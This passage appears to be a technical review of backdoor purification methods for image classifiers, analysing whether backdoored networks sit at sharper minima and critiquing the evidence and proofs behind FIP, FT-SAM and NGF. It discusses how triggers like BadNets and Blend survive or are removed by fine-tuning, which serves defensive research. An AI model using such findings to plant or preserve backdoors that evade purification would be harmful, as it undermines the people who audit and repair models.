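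The trigger also affects how separable a backdoor is. IMS was less effective against Blend and SSBA, an attack that hides a different faint pattern in each image. This is consistent with the difficulty SSD and XLF had with the stripe pattern. In a small trial on vision transformers, IMS masked the dimensions in which each block of the network represents the image. Median ASR was at most 6.9% for BadNets and BPP, an attack that subtly reduces the number of colours. For the input-aware attack it stayed between 67 and 73%, and using 100 clean images per class worked no better than using two. Dunnett and colleagues suggest that masking other components of a transformer may work better, such as the matrices that determine which parts of an image it relates to each other.

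## Whether backdoored networks sit at sharper minima

Fine-tuning methods adjust weights throughout the network, so they don't require identifying the neurons that carry the trigger. FIP adds an idea about the direction of that adjustment, which depends on three claims: that training on poisoned data leaves a network at a sharper minimum than training on clean data, that purification moves it to a flatter one, and that this flattening removes the backdoor. There is decent evidence that backdoored networks are sharper in some sense, and purified networks were much flatter, but the case that flattening removes the backdoor is weak.

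### How sharp the networks were

Karim and colleagues trained PreActResNet18 networks, a variant of ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 with a 10% poison rate for most attacks. For the network with the BadNets backdoor, the Hessian's largest eigenvalue was 573.8 and its trace was 6,625.8. Across eight attacks, the largest eigenvalue ranged from 514.1 for SIG to 717.6 for CLB, the clean-label attack by Turner and colleagues. In the 2023 paper, Karim and colleagues report a largest eigenvalue of 20.1 for a network without a backdoor, so the BadNets network was almost 29 times as sharp in its sharpest direction.

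If the quadratic approximation holds that far, a step of length 0.1 in that direction raises the BadNets network's loss by ½ × 573.8 × 0.1² = 2.87. That is more than 2.30, the loss of a network that gives all ten classes equal probability. The same step raises the benign network's loss by 0.10. But most directions are flat in both networks. The BadNets network has about 11 million weights, so a random step of the same length would raise its loss by around 0.000003 on average.

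Early in training, the benign network and the four backdoored networks in the comparison had similar curvature. After about 100 epochs (passes through the training data), when ACC and ASR were close to their final values, the backdoored networks were clearly sharper. Karim and colleagues think they become sharper because they have to fit both clean and poisoned data. The learning rate was cut tenfold every 100 epochs, and smaller steps let training settle in sharper minima, so the schedule may partly explain the timing. But a schedule shared by all the networks wouldn't explain the gap between them.

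Poor clean accuracy doesn't explain the curvature either. Of the eight backdoored networks, the Blend network had the highest clean accuracy (94.11%) and the second-highest curvature, while the SIG network had the lowest clean accuracy (88.64%) and the lowest curvature.

Each Hessian came from a single batch of 200 images, or 0.4% of the training set. Another batch would have given a different number, but probably not one 29 times smaller. The contents of the batch are a bigger problem than its size.

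### Which images went into the Hessian

In 2023, Karim and colleagues wrote that they computed the loss on the clean training set. In the appendix of the 2024 paper, Karim and colleagues describe a mixture of clean images and triggered images, all with their true labels, so that a patched frog counts as a frog. For BadNets, Blend, the input-aware attack and Trojan (whose trigger strongly activates chosen neurons), the eigenvalues and traces before purification are the same in both papers to the first decimal place. Two different sets of images would almost never produce that, so at least one of the descriptions must be wrong. (The values after purification coincide too, although the two papers introduce different methods.)

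If the images were all clean, the result is surprising, because it means that a backdoor affects how the network handles even images without the trigger. If the batch included triggered images with true labels, much of the sharpness may simply reflect that the backdoor works.

The reason is the curvature of the scores, the part of the Hessian that the Fisher matrix leaves out. Its weight grows with the network's error on the given label, 2(1 − p), where p is the probability the network assigns to that label. For a clean frog that the network recognises with probability 0.99, the error is 0.02. For a patched frog that it calls an airplane, with a probability of only 0.001 for "frog", the error is 1.998, so the curvature of the scores has about 100 times as much weight.

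With a 10% poison rate, a batch of 200 would contain about 20 triggered images. If the backdoored network were exactly as flat as the benign one on the other 180, the triggered images would need a largest eigenvalue of at least (573.8 − 0.9 × 20.1)/0.1, or about 5,560, to bring the whole batch to 573.8. Neither paper gives separate figures for clean and triggered images, so we can't tell whether this happened.

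The word "minimum" also doesn't fit this mixture, because the weights are at a minimum of the loss the attacker used, not of the loss in the 2024 appendix. Training pushed the network towards "airplane" on patched frogs, so the loss for the label "frog" has a steep slope there.

The clean-label attacks are the best evidence that wrong answers don't explain all the sharpness. In these attacks, the network learned the triggered training images with their true labels. If Karim and colleagues took the batch from the training data as they describe, the CLB network should have made few errors on it, yet it was the sharpest of the eight. This may be because Turner and colleagues' method deliberately makes the poisoned images hard to recognise, and fitting hard images may itself produce a sharp minimum.

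### The theoretical argument

In their 2023 paper, Karim and colleagues give an intuitive argument, not a proof, that backdoored networks sit at sharper minima. They argue that a trigger is a small change to the image that causes a large change in the prediction, and that the network has to become less smooth in its weights to accommodate this. But sensitivity to the image doesn't imply sensitivity to the weights. In the tiny model with the score wx + vz, the loss on clean images has no curvature with respect to the patch weight v, however large v is. Even on a patched image, that curvature is p(1 − p), which is below 0.01 once the model is 99% sure. Whether a backdoor makes the minimum sharper therefore depends on how the network implements it.

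The 2024 paper replaces the intuition with Theorem 1, which uses Lipschitz constants. Let ℓ(x, θ) be the loss on image x with its true label when the weights are θ. The gradient of ℓ is L-Lipschitz if

‖∇ℓ(x, θ₁) − ∇ℓ(x, θ₂)‖ ≤ L·‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ for every pair of weight settings θ₁ and θ₂

The smallest such L is the fastest rate at which the gradient changes anywhere, so it is a ceiling on the curvature. Write L_c for the constant on clean images and L_b for the constant on triggered ones. The theorem states that L_c < L_b, and that L_b is the ceiling for a backdoored network's loss on the mixture of both. The proof by Karim and colleagues goes roughly as follows:

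1. Every image in the mixture is either clean or triggered, so the gradient changes by at most the larger of the two changes.
2. Let θ₁ be the weights of the trained, backdoored network. It calls a patched frog an airplane, so the loss for the label "frog" has a large gradient.
3. A small group of weights carries the trigger. Change the weights slightly, to θ₂, and the trigger stops working. The network now recognises the patched frog, and the gradient becomes small.
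4. On a clean frog, the network is right at both θ₁ and θ₂, so the gradient hardly changes.
5. The gradient therefore changes more on triggered images than on clean ones between θ₁ and θ₂, and so L_b must be larger than L_c.

The last step doesn't follow. It compares the gradients at one pair of weight settings, but a Lipschitz constant has to hold for all pairs. Suppose that between θ₁ and θ₂ the gradient changes at a rate of 2 on clean images and 50 on triggered ones. Between another pair, the rate on clean images might reach 1,000, while the rate on triggered images never exceeds 300 for any pair. L_c would then be larger than L_b, the opposite of what the theorem states.

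A more basic problem is that the constants cover all weight settings, so they don't depend on where training ended up. A healthy PreActResNet18 and a backdoored one have the same architecture and differ only in their weights, so they have the same L_c and the same L_b. The theorem therefore compares two sets of images, not two networks. A useful version would have to cover only weights near those of each trained network. It would also need a lower bound on the curvature there, because a large upper bound is compatible with a very flat minimum.

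Step 3 also assumes much of what the theorem is supposed to explain. If a slight change in a few weights can turn "airplane" back into "frog", then the loss on patched frogs is already sharp in those weights. Karim and colleagues base this assumption on pruning studies such as ANP. Pruning sometimes disabled a trigger by removing a handful of neurons, but setting a neuron to zero isn't a slight change, and faint triggers spread over the whole image seemed to share more of the network with ordinary recognition. The proof also doesn't cover clean-label attacks, at least for the training images, because step 2 requires a true label that differs from the attacker's.

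None of this makes the measurements wrong. It means that they have to stand without the theorem.

### The same function can be sharp or flat

A well-known objection to any argument from the Hessian goes back to Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues' *Sharp minima can generalize for deep nets* (2017). A neural network's weights can change, and the Hessian with them, without changing what the network computes.

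A network with two weights is enough to show it. A neuron multiplies its input by w and passes on positive values, and the next layer multiplies the result by v. For a positive input of 1 the output is vw. If the correct output is 1 and the loss is ½(vw − 1)², every pair of positive weights with vw = 1 is a perfect solution, and all of these pairs give the same output for every input. The largest eigenvalue at such a point is v² + w², which is also the trace:

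| w | v | Output for input 1 | Largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 100.01 |

The second network is 50 times as sharp, but no input could tell the two apart.

Normalisation layers make this easier. If a layer's output goes straight into batch normalisation, doubling all of that layer's weights has essentially no effect on the network's predictions, but it divides the curvature with respect to those weights by four. PreActResNet18 has many such layers. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each training step, can therefore raise the curvature of these layers without changing what they do.

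So a network could in principle become much flatter and keep its backdoor intact, which means that a low eigenvalue does not by itself stop the trigger from working. The Fisher trace has the same problem, since it changes in the same way when the weights are rescaled. The measured gap may still be more than an artifact of rescaling, though. To bring the eigenvalue from 573.8 down to 20.1 by rescaling alone, training on clean data would have to make the relevant weights more than five times as large, and there is no obvious reason why it would.

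A fairer measure changes each weight in proportion to its size. In the example, increasing both weights by 1% changes the output from 1 to 1.0201 in either network. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure of this kind, called magnitude-aware sharpness, because rescaling can make a sharp minimum look flat.

### Evidence from other groups

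When Wu and Wang perturbed neurons, the backdoored networks made more errors than the healthy one. Their experiment is close to a test with proportional changes. Rescaling can't produce that result, and neither can wrong answers on triggered images, because all the images were clean. But the changes went up to tens of percent, so the experiment measures the wider surroundings of the minimum more than the Hessian at the minimum.

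Tan and colleagues wanted a way to check the quality of a trained network when its accuracy on test images might be misleading. They weren't trying to remove backdoors. They start from SAM, an optimizer that at each step looks for a nearby point where the loss is higher and uses the gradient there to update the weights. If training continues with SAM, a network at a wide, flat minimum should stay in a flat region, while one at a narrow minimum should move to a steeper region.

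Directional sharpness measures this over a few steps, ten by default. At each step t, the procedure draws 16 training images and computes their loss Lₜ and their sharpness

sₜ = ρ·‖T·∇Lₜ‖

where ρ is a small radius and T multiplies each slope by the size of its weight. It then makes one SAM update. The final score is the standard deviation of log(sₜ²/Lₜ) over the steps, so it measures how much the sharpness fluctuates and not how high it is. The static version of the measure is a single value of s, computed on the whole training set without any updates.

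In the backdoor test, one VGG-16 network learned from clean CIFAR-10 images and another from data with 1% BadNets poison. They had practically the same clean accuracy. Tan and colleagues computed both measures on clean images only, and did the same for four other pairs in which one network was worse than the other. The table gives the worse network's score as a multiple of the better one's:

| What was different about the worse network | Static sharpness | Directional sharpness |
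|---|---|---|
| 1% BadNets poison | 1.7 | 16.4 |
| Coloured square that gives away the label, with probability 0.5 per image | 1.0 | 11.9 |
| 10% wrong labels, training stopped early | 1.0 | 5.6 |
| 10% wrong labels, 200 epochs | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| Ordinary training instead of SAM | 1.2 | 4.2 |

This is the most direct independent support for the claim that backdoored networks are sharper, because it avoids both the triggered images and the simplest form of the rescaling problem. Static sharpness differs by a factor of only 1.7, compared with 29 in the Hessian measurements. The two factors aren't comparable, because static sharpness here is a weighted length of the gradient, which can be close to zero even at a very sharp minimum.

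The test also involves only one pair of networks and one attack, so we can't tell how much the ratio would vary between training runs. However, Tan and colleagues found that directional sharpness remained the best of their signals for language models and for an attack designed with sharpness in mind.

A high score doesn't prove that a network has a backdoor, either. Networks trained with wrong labels also had higher scores, and after 200 epochs their static sharpness relative to a clean network was about the same as the backdoored network's. An ordinary network looked sharp next to one trained with SAM. In another comparison of two networks without backdoors, directional sharpness was 5.711 after ordinary training and 1.123 after SAM, but static sharpness was lower after ordinary training (0.170) than after SAM (0.195). A defender who has only the suspect network can't tell whether its score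 is high for a network of that kind. Tan and colleagues suggest using similar networks of known quality to choose a threshold.

Their explanation for the weakness of the static measure has a link to Fisher information. Suppose that two images have gradients of 3 and −3 with respect to some weight. The average is zero, so the whole data set looks flat, while a batch with just one of the images does not. For the simpler version of sharpness without T, the mean squared value on small batches exceeds the squared value on the full data set by approximately

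(ρ²/B) × mean of ‖gᵢ‖²

where B is the batch size and gᵢ is the gradient on image i. This approximation holds when the gradients of different images mostly cancel. The mean on the right is the trace of the empirical Fisher, the very quantity that FIP penalises. A sharpness measure on small batches can therefore pick up a large Fisher trace that the full-batch gradient hides.

Tan and colleagues assume that backdoors and other faults make the gradients of different images cancel more. But cancellation alone can't distinguish a backdoored network, because the average gradient is close to zero at any minimum, including a healthy network's. Larger gradients on individual images would distinguish it, but the theorem behind the formula doesn't show that backdoors cause them. Tan and colleagues also point out that a backdoor need not affect how well a network generalises, since triggered images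 may lie outside the ordinary data. The link between sharp minima and poor generalisation is therefore not enough to connect sharpness with backdoors.

### Does flattening remove the trigger?

In every successful case that Karim and colleagues measured, the purified network was far flatter than the backdoored one. The table combines results from their two papers, and each entry gives the largest eigenvalue, then the ASR in percent. Results for the two kinds of fine-tuning come from the 2023 paper, and those for ANP and FIP come from the 2024 paper.

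| Treatment | BadNets | Blend | Trojan | Input-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 573.8 / 100 | 715.5 / 100 | 616.3 / 100 | 564.2 / 100 |
| Fine-tuning, last layer only | 556.1 / 98.27 | 541.7 / 97.29 | 613.0 / 96.25 | 446.5 / 93.58 |
| ANP | 8.42 / 6.87 | 8.65 / 5.77 | 9.41 / 5.78 | 11.34 / 8.73 |
| Fine-tuning, all layers | 4.42 / 4.87 | 4.65 / 4.77 | 3.41 / 3.78 | 2.34 / 4.73 |
| FIP | 2.79 / 1.86 | 2.43 / 0.38 | 2.74 / 2.64 | 1.19 / 1.17 |

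In each column, a lower eigenvalue always goes with a lower ASR. Karim and colleagues also found that networks were flatter after purification in tests with five attacks on a 12-class subset of ImageNet. In their plots, the eigenvalue and ASR fall together as FIP runs.

But a successful repair could instead cause the flatness. If the Hessian was computed on data that included triggered images with their true labels, then any method that makes the network recognise those images again also shrinks its errors on them, which lowers the curvature. This would explain why ANP and fine-tuning all layers ended up with eigenvalues so close to FIP's, even though neither has a term for the curvature.

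The original ANP involves no fine-tuning, so neither extra training nor rescaling can account for the drop from 573.8 to 8.42. The sharp directions must depend heavily on the neurons that ANP removed. This fits the idea that the backdoor causes the sharpness, but it doesn't support the idea that removing the sharpness removes the backdoor.

The benign network has no backdoor, yet its eigenvalue was 20.1, higher than that of any successfully purified network in the table. After ANP, the BadNets network was less than half as sharp as the benign one but still gave the attacker's answer on 6.87% of triggered images. Curvature is therefore a poor guide to whether a trigger works, at least below some level of sharpness. Karim and colleagues noticed that their purified network was flatter than the benign one, but said only that the extra flatness didn't make it more accurate.

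A causal test would change the curvature and hold everything else fixed. Attackers who penalise sharpness while planting a backdoor still reach an ASR of 76 to 96%, so a backdoor can work despite the penalty. The closest test on the defender's side is fast FIP without the Fisher trace penalty. Karim and colleagues report that training on clean images this way lowers ASR on BadNets from 100% to 5.54%, compared with 1.86% when the penalty is included. The penalty seems to help, but most of the drop happens without it. They don't report the curvature of the network trained without the penalty, so it may have become flat anyway.

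## Two earlier ways to a flatter minimum: FT-SAM and natural gradient fine-tuning

Two methods from 2023 aim for a flatter minimum by changing the steps fine-tuning takes. FT-SAM fine-tunes the whole network with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). Natural Gradient Fine-tuning (NGF), the forerunner of FIP, retrains only the last layer and uses the Fisher matrix to compute each step. Both removed backdoors that ordinary fine-tuning of the same layers left in place. But on a network that already fits the clean set, both also take much larger steps than ordinary fine-tuning, which may explain as much of their success as flatness does.

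### Two gradients for every step

Ordinary fine-tuning lowers the loss at the current weights. SAM instead lowers the highest loss within a small distance of them, so the bottom of a narrow valley is no longer a good place to stop. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, applied a version of SAM that lets large weights move further than small ones. Their method, FT-SAM, looks for the weights w that solve

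min over w of max over ε of L(w + ε), where ‖T⁻¹ε‖ ≤ ρ

Here L is the loss on the clean set, ρ is a fixed radius, and T is a diagonal matrix of the weights' absolute values. Multiplying ε by T⁻¹ divides each change by the size of its weight, so the limit applies to relative changes.

The inner maximum is too expensive to find exactly, so FT-SAM approximates it from the slope. Let g be the gradient at w, and write ε = Tu, so that the condition becomes ‖u‖ ≤ ρ. For small changes, L(w + Tu) ≈ L(w) + u·Tg, which is largest when u points in the same direction as Tg. This gives the two parts of the update:

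1. Find the worst nearby point: ε = ρ·T²g / ‖Tg‖
2. Take the gradient there, but apply it to the original weights: w_new = w − η·∇L(w + ε), where η is the learning rate

Suppose two weights are 2 and 0.5, their slopes are 0.3 and 0.4, and ρ is 0.1. Plain SAM, which has no T, moves them by 0.06 and 0.08. FT-SAM moves them by 0.190 and 0.016, so the larger weight moves 12 times as far as the smaller one, even though its slope is lower.

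Each step of FT-SAM computes two gradients, one to find ε and another at w + ε, and each requires a forward and a backward pass through the network. The second gradient depends on ε, so the two cannot be computed in parallel, and a step takes about twice as long as in ordinary fine-tuning.

With the best u, the approximate loss becomes L(w) + ρ‖Tg‖. The added term is the magnitude-aware sharpness that Tan and colleagues measured, so FT-SAM penalises that quantity almost directly.

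As a side effect, the update can take much longer steps than ordinary gradient descent near a minimum, because the formula for ε divides by ‖Tg‖ and the displacement therefore doesn't shrink when the gradient does. Suppose the loss is 50a², which has a curvature of 100, and a is 0.001. The ordinary gradient is 0.1. Plain SAM with a radius of 0.1 instead uses the gradient at a = 0.101, which is 10.1, so its step is 101 times as long at the same learning rate.

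### Neurons with large weights

Zhu and colleagues first asked why ordinary fine-tuning often fails. They fine-tuned a PreActResNet18 with a Blend backdoor on 2,500 clean CIFAR-10 images for 100 epochs, and ASR fell only from 97.71% to 82.22%. The weights of most of the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer barely changed. The gradients were tiny because the network already fitted the clean images, and they were no larger for neurons involved in the backdoor than for the others.

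Zhu and colleagues identified those neurons by comparing each neuron's output on clean images with its output on the same images with the trigger, which a defender can't do without the trigger. In networks with ten different backdoors, the neurons that responded most to the trigger tended to have the largest weights. The matrix T therefore directs more of the perturbation to these neurons, even if the defender doesn't know which they are. After FT-SAM, the weights were smaller overall, and those of the most trigger-sensitive neurons had shrunk the most.

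This correlation doesn't show that large weights cause the backdoor, or that shrinking them removes it. Zhu and colleagues tested shrinking more directly in the preprint's appendix by replacing SAM with a penalty on the squared size of the weights. The penalty weakened backdoors somewhat, but the best penalty strength varied a lot between attacks, and removing backdoors completely usually lowered clean accuracy a lot. Plain SAM, without T, also did worse than FT-SAM on average in both ASR and ACC, especially against the harder attacks. Weight size seems to be a useful guide to where to perturb the network, but shrinking all the weights is a poor substitute for SAM.

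### How well FT-SAM worked

The main tests used a 10% poison rate and the same learning rate, 0.01, for FT-SAM and ordinary fine-tuning. The table shows ASR in percent on CIFAR-10 with clean sets of 5,000, 2,500 and 500 images. The SSBA attack hides a different faint pattern in each image.

| Backdoor | Fine-tuning: 5,000 / 2,500 / 500 | FT-SAM: 5,000 / 2,500 / 500 |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.17 / 1.70 / 6.14 | 1.26 / 1.63 / 1.29 |
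| WaNet | 1.50 / 1.26 / 9.79 | 0.78 / 0.96 / 0.91 |
| Input-aware | 10.44 / 65.85 / 69.51 | 0.93 / 1.07 / 0.81 |
| Blend | 77.20 / 82.22 / 87.98 | 3.94 / 4.91 / 3.01 |
| SSBA | 65.32 / 90.04 / 94.87 | 2.63 / 2.80 / 1.51 |
| Trojan | 99.61 / 35.50 / 99.70 | 2.50 / 4.12 / 4.36 |

Ordinary fine-tuning was enough to remove the BadNets patch backdoor, so success on BadNets alone is weak evidence that a method works. Its results were also erratic. Against Trojan, ordinary fine-tuning did far better with 2,500 images than with 5,000 or 500, which suggests that a single run isn't a reliable baseline. FT-SAM kept ASR below 5% in every case.

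Averaged over all ten attacks, with 2,500 images, FT-SAM left an ASR of 2.47%, compared with 38.81% for ordinary fine-tuning and 30.12% for ANP. Average clean accuracy rose from 91.24% to 92.10%, but only because of the two clean-label attacks. One class makes up 10% of CIFAR-10, so at a 10% poison rate every training image of the attacker's class carries the trigger. The network probably never learned to recognise that class without the trigger, and its clean accuracy was only about 84.5%. Fine-tuning on clean images of the class fixed this. On the other eight attacks, FT-SAM lowered average clean accuracy from 92.9% to 92.4%. With only 500 images, it fell to 90.8%, but the trigger was no harder to remove.

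Clean accuracy fell more on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. With 5,000 clean images, or 25 per class, FT-SAM reduced the average ASR from 89.64% to 1.16%, but clean accuracy fell from 56.35% to 52.18%. Ordinary fine-tuning left clean accuracy higher, at 55.75%, though Zhu and colleagues call FT-SAM's loss slight.

They also changed the radius ρ between tests, using 2 for CIFAR-10, 8 for Tiny ImageNet, and 6 for the VGG19 architecture. They report that results on CIFAR-10 change little over a wide range of ρ, although a small radius may leave backdoors that are harder to remove, such as Blend, in place.

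FT-SAM can also follow pruning. When Zhu and colleagues ran it after ANP, ASR on Blend fell from 57.38% to 2.57%, while ordinary fine-tuning after ANP left it at 42.28%. Combining FT-SAM with fine-pruning worked less well. On a clean-label attack, pruning the inactive neurons and then running FT-SAM left an ASR of 33.76%, compared with 3.52% for FT-SAM alone.

### Steepest descent in predictions

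An ordinary gradient step lowers the loss as fast as possible for a given change in the weights, but equal changes in two weights can have very different effects on the network's predictions. NGF uses the natural gradient, which lowers the loss as fast as possible for a given change in the predictions.

For a small step δ, the Fisher matrix F gives that change as approximately ½δᵀFδ, so the best step solves

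minimise ∇L·δ, where ½δᵀFδ = c

for some small constant c. At the solution, the gradient of the objective must be proportional to the gradient of the constraint, so ∇L + λFδ = 0 for some number λ. Solving for δ gives δ = −(1/λ)F⁻¹∇L, and with the learning rate η in place of 1/λ the update is

θ_new = θ − η·F⁻¹∇L

If the constraint limited the ordinary length of δ instead, F would drop out and the result would be ordinary gradient descent.

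For the earlier loss ½(100a² + b²), the ordinary gradient is (100a, b). A learning rate of 0.01 takes a to zero in one step but reduces b by only 1%. A learning rate of 0.03 turns a into −2a, then 4a, and the loss diverges. If F equals the Hessian, the natural gradient is (a, b), so one step with a learning rate of 1 reaches the minimum.

The derivation doesn't guarantee that optimisers of this kind help a network reach smooth minima, though Karim and colleagues later wrote that they usually do. Ordinary gradient descent with learning rate η can't settle where the curvature exceeds 2/η, so a high learning rate keeps it out of sharp minima. The natural gradient step corrects for curvature, so it can settle in a sharp minimum as easily as in a flat one.

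### Why NGF trains only the last layer

The natural gradient is hard to use because it requires F⁻¹, the inverse of the Fisher matrix. For all 11 million weights of a PreActResNet18, the Fisher matrix would take up nearly 500 terabytes. The last layer, which turns 512 features into scores for ten classes, has only 5,120 weights, so its Fisher matrix has about 26 million entries and takes up roughly 100 megabytes. Inverting an N × N matrix takes on the order of N³ operations, or 10¹¹ for the last layer and 10²¹ for the whole network.

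The advantage shrinks with more classes. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the same last layer would have 512,000 weights and its Fisher matrix would take up about a terabyte, so inverting it would require a shortcut.

NGF works as follows:

1. Freeze every layer except the last and save a copy of its weights.
2. Use the clean set to estimate how much each of these weights matters for ordinary images. A penalty, which FIP also uses, then discourages changes to the important ones.
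3. Draw a batch of clean images and compute the gradient of the loss plus the penalty.
4. Compute the last layer's Fisher matrix, multiply the gradient by its inverse and take a step.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4.

The Fisher matrix in step 4 may have no inverse. If it uses the labels in the data, each image adds one outer product, so 500 images yield a rank of at most 500, which is too low for a 5,120 × 5,120 matrix to be invertible. The usual remedy is to add a small constant to the diagonal, and the choice of constant affects how far the weights move.

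Karim's group trained only the last layer because fine-tuning the whole network takes a lot of compute and, they argue, often harms clean accuracy. But NGF leaves every earlier layer as the attacker trained it, so it can only stop the last layer from predicting "airplane" when patch-detecting neurons fire. This works only if the patch activates features that clean images also activate, since clean images can't retrain the last layer's response to features they don't activate.

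### Layer, step size or curvature?

The NGF paper's main comparison uses BadNets on CIFAR-10, where ASR started at 100%. SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the ordinary optimiser that uses one batch at a time.

| Method | Weights trained | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | Last layer | 98.27 |
| NGF | Last layer | 1.86 |
| SGD | All layers | 4.87 |

NGF did much better than SGD when both tuned the same layer. But SGD on the whole network came within three percentage points of NGF, without Fisher information or any protection against sharp minima. For this backdoor, tuning the earlier layers too helped almost as much as changing the optimiser.

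It is also unlikely that SGD on the last layer was stuck in a sharp minimum while NGF escaped to a flatter one. The scores are linear in the last layer's weights, so the usual loss is convex in those weights and has no separate minima to get stuck in. Changing the last layer can still change the curvature of the whole network's loss, but SGD and the natural gradient minimize the same convex loss and differ in speed and route.

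Like FT-SAM, the natural gradient keeps moving the weights after the ordinary gradient has nearly vanished. In the one-weight model from the Fisher information section, with x = 2 and the label 1, the ordinary gradient shrinks from 0.2 to 0.02 as the model's confidence rises from 0.9 to 0.99. The Fisher information shrinks from 0.36 to 0.0396. The natural gradient step is the gradient divided by the Fisher information, so it only shrinks from 0.56 to 0.51. With the empirical Fisher, the step would grow from 5 to 50 unless a term were added to the denominator.

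If SGD on the last layer fails only because it is slow, it should succeed given enough time. Karim's group extended it to 2,500 epochs, and it removed some backdoors but not others. Slow progress explains the earlier failure on the backdoors it removed. Removing the others may take a different optimization path, or just more steps, since SGD moves extremely slowly in directions with little curvature.

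Results for ordinary fine-tuning of all layers also suggest that step size matters. The NGF paper reports an ASR of 4.77% on Blend after such fine-tuning, while Zhu and colleagues report 82.22% for the same architecture, dataset and poison rate. The two groups trained their own networks and may have used different versions of the trigger, but so large a gap suggests that the settings matter a great deal. Wu and Wang removed more of the backdoors by ordinary fine-tuning when they doubled the learning rate, though clean accuracy fell somewhat.

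The same learning rate doesn't give SGD, SAM and the natural gradient steps of equal size, so a fairer test would tune it separately for each until all three moved the weights equally far, and then compare ASR. FT-SAM has one piece of evidence in its favour that step size can't explain. Its gradients were largest for the neurons that responded most to the trigger, so it changed those neurons more than the others.

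### What became of the two methods

FT-SAM has become a common baseline. In the 2024 FIP paper, Karim and colleagues criticise it for doubling the computation and for using no information about which weights matter for clean images. In their CIFAR-10 tests, it lowered clean accuracy by 4.53 points on average. With BadNets, clean accuracy fell from 92.96% to 86.17%, whereas Zhu and colleagues saw a small rise for that attack with 2,500 clean images and a loss of about three points with 500.

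In independent tests by Dunnett and colleagues, FT-SAM typically reduced clean accuracy a lot with two clean images per class but not at all with 100. The criticism therefore seems too harsh except when clean data are scarce. Some backdoors also return with further training, so a low ASR straight after FT-SAM doesn't show that the removal will last.

NGF has had less influence on later work, even that of its creators. Karim and colleagues mention the natural gradient in the FIP paper only to say that it takes too much computation, because it requires inverting a matrix, and they leave NGF out of their comparisons. Their objection is correct for a whole network but not for a last layer with 5,120 weights. FIP keeps the penalty that protects important weights and drops the inversion. Its reported ASR on BadNets is 1.86%, the same as NGF's, and the two methods have identical ASRs on nine of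 the 13 CIFAR-10 attacks that both papers cover. Two different methods should not agree to two decimal places so often, so the FIP paper offers no usable evidence on whether FIP improves on NGF.

The group that developed NGF also tried a method that needs no Fisher matrix. *Augmented Neural Fine-Tuning for Efficient Backdoor Purification* (Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes the network on clean images with MixUp, which blends pairs of images and their labels. Blended images are harder to fit than the originals, so the network's errors on them, and therefore its gradients, should be larger.

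## How Fisher Information guided Purification works

FT-SAM and NGF change the steps that fine-tuning takes. Fisher Information guided Purification (FIP) keeps ordinary gradient descent and changes the quantity that the descent minimises. Karim and colleagues add two penalties to the loss on the clean set:

min over θ of [ L(θ) + η_F·Tr(F) + (η_r/2)·Σᵢ F̄ᵢ·(θᵢ − θ̄ᵢ)² ]

L is the same cross-entropy loss that vanilla fine-tuning uses. The trace penalty, η_F·Tr(F), is meant to remove the backdoor by moving the network to a flatter minimum. The final sum is a retention penalty, meant to preserve clean accuracy by discouraging changes to weights that matter for clean images. In that sum, θ̄ᵢ and F̄ᵢ are the value of weight i and its diagonal Fisher entry in the backdoored network. Both stay fixed during purification, while F changes with the weights. The constants η_F and η_r set the strength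 of the two penalties.

All three parts of FIP's objective use only clean images, and FIP doesn't look for the trigger or the neurons that respond to it. It can therefore remove a backdoor only if the changes that lower this objective also happen to weaken the network's response to the trigger.

### From the Hessian to the Fisher trace

Since Karim and colleagues believe that sharpness sustains the backdoor, they would ideally penalise the sharpness itself and minimise L(θ) + λ_max(H). Standard methods can estimate λ_max without writing out the whole Hessian, but they need many passes through the network, and fine-tuning would have to repeat them at every step. Lemma 1 in the paper replaces λ_max with something cheaper:

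λ_max(H) ≤ Tr(H) ≈ Tr(F)

The inequality holds if no eigenvalue is negative, because the trace is the sum of the eigenvalues and is then at least as large as the largest one. The approximation relies on the identity F = E[−∇² log p].

Karim and colleagues say the inequality "follows trivially", but it holds only when the eigenvalues other than the largest add up to zero or more, a condition they don't state. For example, eigenvalues of 10, 1 and −4 add up to 7, which is less than 10. The condition is always met at an exact minimum of the loss, because a minimum has no directions of negative curvature. During fine-tuning, the weights are usually not at a minimum, so large negative eigenvalues could break the bound.

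The approximation needs the Fisher matrix to be close to the Hessian, which it is when the network's probabilities match the labels well. There is some evidence for this in ordinary training. Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2020), in *Catastrophic Fisher Explosion*, found that Tr(F) and Tr(H) stay close while image classifiers train, but they computed F with labels drawn from the network's own probabilities. Lemma 1 uses the empirical Fisher, which is far too small on confident correct predictions, and these should make up most of the clean set. Karim and colleagues report Hessian traces before and after purification but no Fisher traces, so their measurements don't test the approximation.

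Even where both conditions hold, the lemma gives only an upper limit on λ_max. Lowering that limit doesn't have to lower λ_max, because a network could lose many small eigenvalues and keep its largest one. In practice, the limit was fairly tight. In the eight backdoored networks that Karim and colleagues measured, the Hessian's trace was 10.6 to 14.5 times its largest eigenvalue before FIP and 6.1 to 7.3 times after. With about 11 million eigenvalues, the ratio could have been in the millions. A few sharp directions evidently account for most of the trace, so a penalty that really reduced the trace would have to flatten some of them.

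### A penalty on the slopes of individual images

The trace of F is the mean squared length of the gradient, E[‖g‖²], where g is the gradient for one image. The trace penalty therefore grows with the steepness of the loss on each clean image. Keeping it small is a stronger condition than being at a minimum, where the gradients of different images only have to cancel.

To descend on the penalty, training needs its gradient. Differentiating the squared length of g with respect to weight j gives

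∂/∂θⱼ Σᵢ gᵢ² = 2·Σᵢ gᵢ·(∂gᵢ/∂θⱼ)

The gᵢ are first derivatives of the loss, so ∂gᵢ/∂θⱼ is a second derivative, an entry of the Hessian H for that image. The gradient of ‖g‖² is 2Hg. Training software can compute this product without storing H, by differentiating ‖g‖² through all the operations that produced g. This extra pass takes time and memory, so Karim and colleagues do it only once every ten steps.

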